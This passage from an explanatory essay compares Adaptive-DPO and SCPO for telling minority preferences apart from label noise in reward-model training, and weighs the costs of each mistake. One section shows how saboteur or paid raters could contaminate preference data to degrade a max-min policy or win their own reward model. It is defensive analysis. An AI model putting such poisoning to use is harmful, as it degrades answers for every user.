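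On the panel, the model can't distinguish a detail-lover's choice from a majority rater's occasional detailed choice, so both lose weight. Halving the weight of all detailed labels raises the fitted concise rate from 0.62 to 0.77, and a weight of 0.41 recovers the majority's true rate of 0.80. A lower weight would exaggerate the majority's preference, as trimming does. Oddly, the product also leaves a label at full weight if every version of the model contradicts it equally firmly, because u is then zero.

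Zhang and colleagues trained the generators on a dataset of 959,000 human preferences and scored the images with automatic models of human preference. On one of these models, ImageReward, the smaller generator scored −0.15 before training, 0.16 after ordinary DPO and 0.43 after Adaptive-DPO. When they flipped 30% of the labels, the DPO score fell to −0.05 and the Adaptive-DPO score to 0.31. The larger generator gained less, scoring 0.87 with DPO, 0.93 with a method for handling randomly flipped labels and 0.95 with Adaptive-DPO.

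The method clearly improved the images by these measures. But we would have to ask people with unusual tastes whether they now get worse images, because models of general human preference can't measure that.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, want a reward model for each of seven countries, using PRISM raters whose country they know. A global reward model first scores each comparison. SCPO then

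1. discards comparisons on which the global model agrees with the country's rater, and
2. gives the others a weight equal to the global model's odds in favor of the rater's choice.

A choice that the global model gives a 40% chance gets a weight of 0.67 (0.4/0.6), and one with a 10% chance gets 0.11. SCPO therefore keeps the minority's disagreements but gives little weight to the strongest ones. Oh and colleagues reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to be an error.

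The first step can distort the minority's taste. If the pooled model is used as the global model on the panel, it predicts the concise response in every pair. The filter then discards the detail-lovers' concise choices and keeps only their detailed ones, so their 80% preference for detail appears unanimous. Trimming has the opposite bias. A looser cutoff of 0.7, which Oh and colleagues use in their tuned version, keeps both kinds of choice. With their tuned weights, it gives a rate of 72%.

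Their results show the same problem. The table gives the smaller reward model's average accuracy over the seven countries, on all test comparisons and on those the global model gets wrong.

| Accuracy (%) | All comparisons | Global model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6 | 0 |
| Trained on all the country's comparisons | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 |
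| Filter and weights | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Filtering alone made the model contradict the global model too often. The tuned version had the best overall accuracy, but it predicted the country's disagreements barely better than ordinary training did. Choosing which comparisons to keep helped. SCPO's selection gave 63.7%, while a random selection of the same size with the same weights gave 60.3%. With a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, ordinary training reached 62.9%, weights alone 63.0%, and the tuned combination only 61.8%.

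Oh and colleagues also compared the reward models with survey answers from four countries. Average similarity rose from 83.0% for the global model to 89.7%, although they chose countries where SCPO had already done well.

| | Adaptive-DPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One image generator for everyone | One reward model per country |
| Signal of a minority label | Versions of the model lean against it and vary | The global model disagrees with it |
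| Treatment | Lower weight | Keep it, but lower its weight if the disagreement is strong |
| Needed at deployment | Nothing about the user | The user's country |

Both methods treat disagreement with a model as a sign of unreliability, and neither tests whether the same rater would give the same answer again. SCPO also treats each country as one group, although Oh and colleagues acknowledge that countries have minorities.

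### The costs of each mistake

If the analyst treats a real minority as noise, its members get a worse product, and the developers may not notice because a test set labeled by majority vote will show an improvement. Some dissatisfied users may also leave, so later feedback would contain even fewer choices favoring detailed responses. On the panel, trimming at β = 0.25 would nearly eliminate detailed responses for 30% of users.

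Mistaking contamination for a latent class gives spammers or attackers their own reward model. The harm depends on who receives the resulting responses. If only users who select "detailed" get that class's policy, thirty paid raters can affect only those users. If the system infers the class from three comparisons, it will also send about 10% of majority users to the wrong policy.

A max-min policy can let saboteurs worsen the answers everyone gets. Suppose the seventy prefer correct answers, thirty saboteurs prefer wrong ones equally strongly, and the starting model answers correctly 90% of the time. At β = 1, training on the pooled reward raises accuracy to 94%, while max-min training lowers it to 69%. At β = 0.25, max-min training lowers it to 50%. Three saboteurs would do as much damage as thirty if the analyst modeled them as a separate class.

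Coin-tossers can also make max-min fail. Their reward is zero for every response, so once the other class's average reward is positive, they are the worst-off class and no policy can raise their reward. The penalty then keeps the policy at the starting model. Developers should therefore leave a noise class out of the objective.

MiCRo's ethics statement recommends testing each reward function on safety datasets and disabling any that gives unusually high scores to rejected responses. It also suggests having people inspect the responses each function scores highest. These checks should catch a class that rewards dangerous or plainly wrong answers, but a company promoting its own product's style would pass them. A sincere minority might fail them if it disagrees with the dataset's labels about what the model should refuse. Developers can limit the damage by using class rewards only for matters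 of taste, such as length and tone, and a common reward for correctness and safety.

The analyst can combine these costs in a simple rule. Let q be her probability that the class is a real group whose preferences should count. Let E be the cost of erasing a real group, and A the cost of giving a false one its own reward. Denoising then has an expected cost of qE, and personalizing has an expected cost of (1 − q)A. Personalizing is cheaper if

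q > A/(A + E).

If new answers would settle the question, asking again is better than either option when it costs less than both qE and (1 − q)A. If they would only reduce her doubt, she should add the expected loss from the remaining mistakes to the cost of asking before making that comparison.

The table applies this rule with q = 0.6 and illustrative costs.

| Use of the class's reward | E | A | Personalize if q exceeds | Best choice at q = 0.6 |
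|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for users who select it | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | Personalize, unless asking again costs less than 0.8 |
| In a max-min policy for everyone | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | Denoise, unless asking again costs less than 6 |

The same evidence can therefore justify different choices in different products. Developers can also lower A, for example by starting with an optional setting and extending the class's influence as evidence accumulates.

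If the group is real but the system can't recognize its members, developers can't personalize and have to choose between maximizing the average reward, protecting the worst-off class, and some other compromise. Shirali and colleagues favor the average but describe the choice as a social and policy question. More data can improve the estimates of what each class would gain or lose, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each class.
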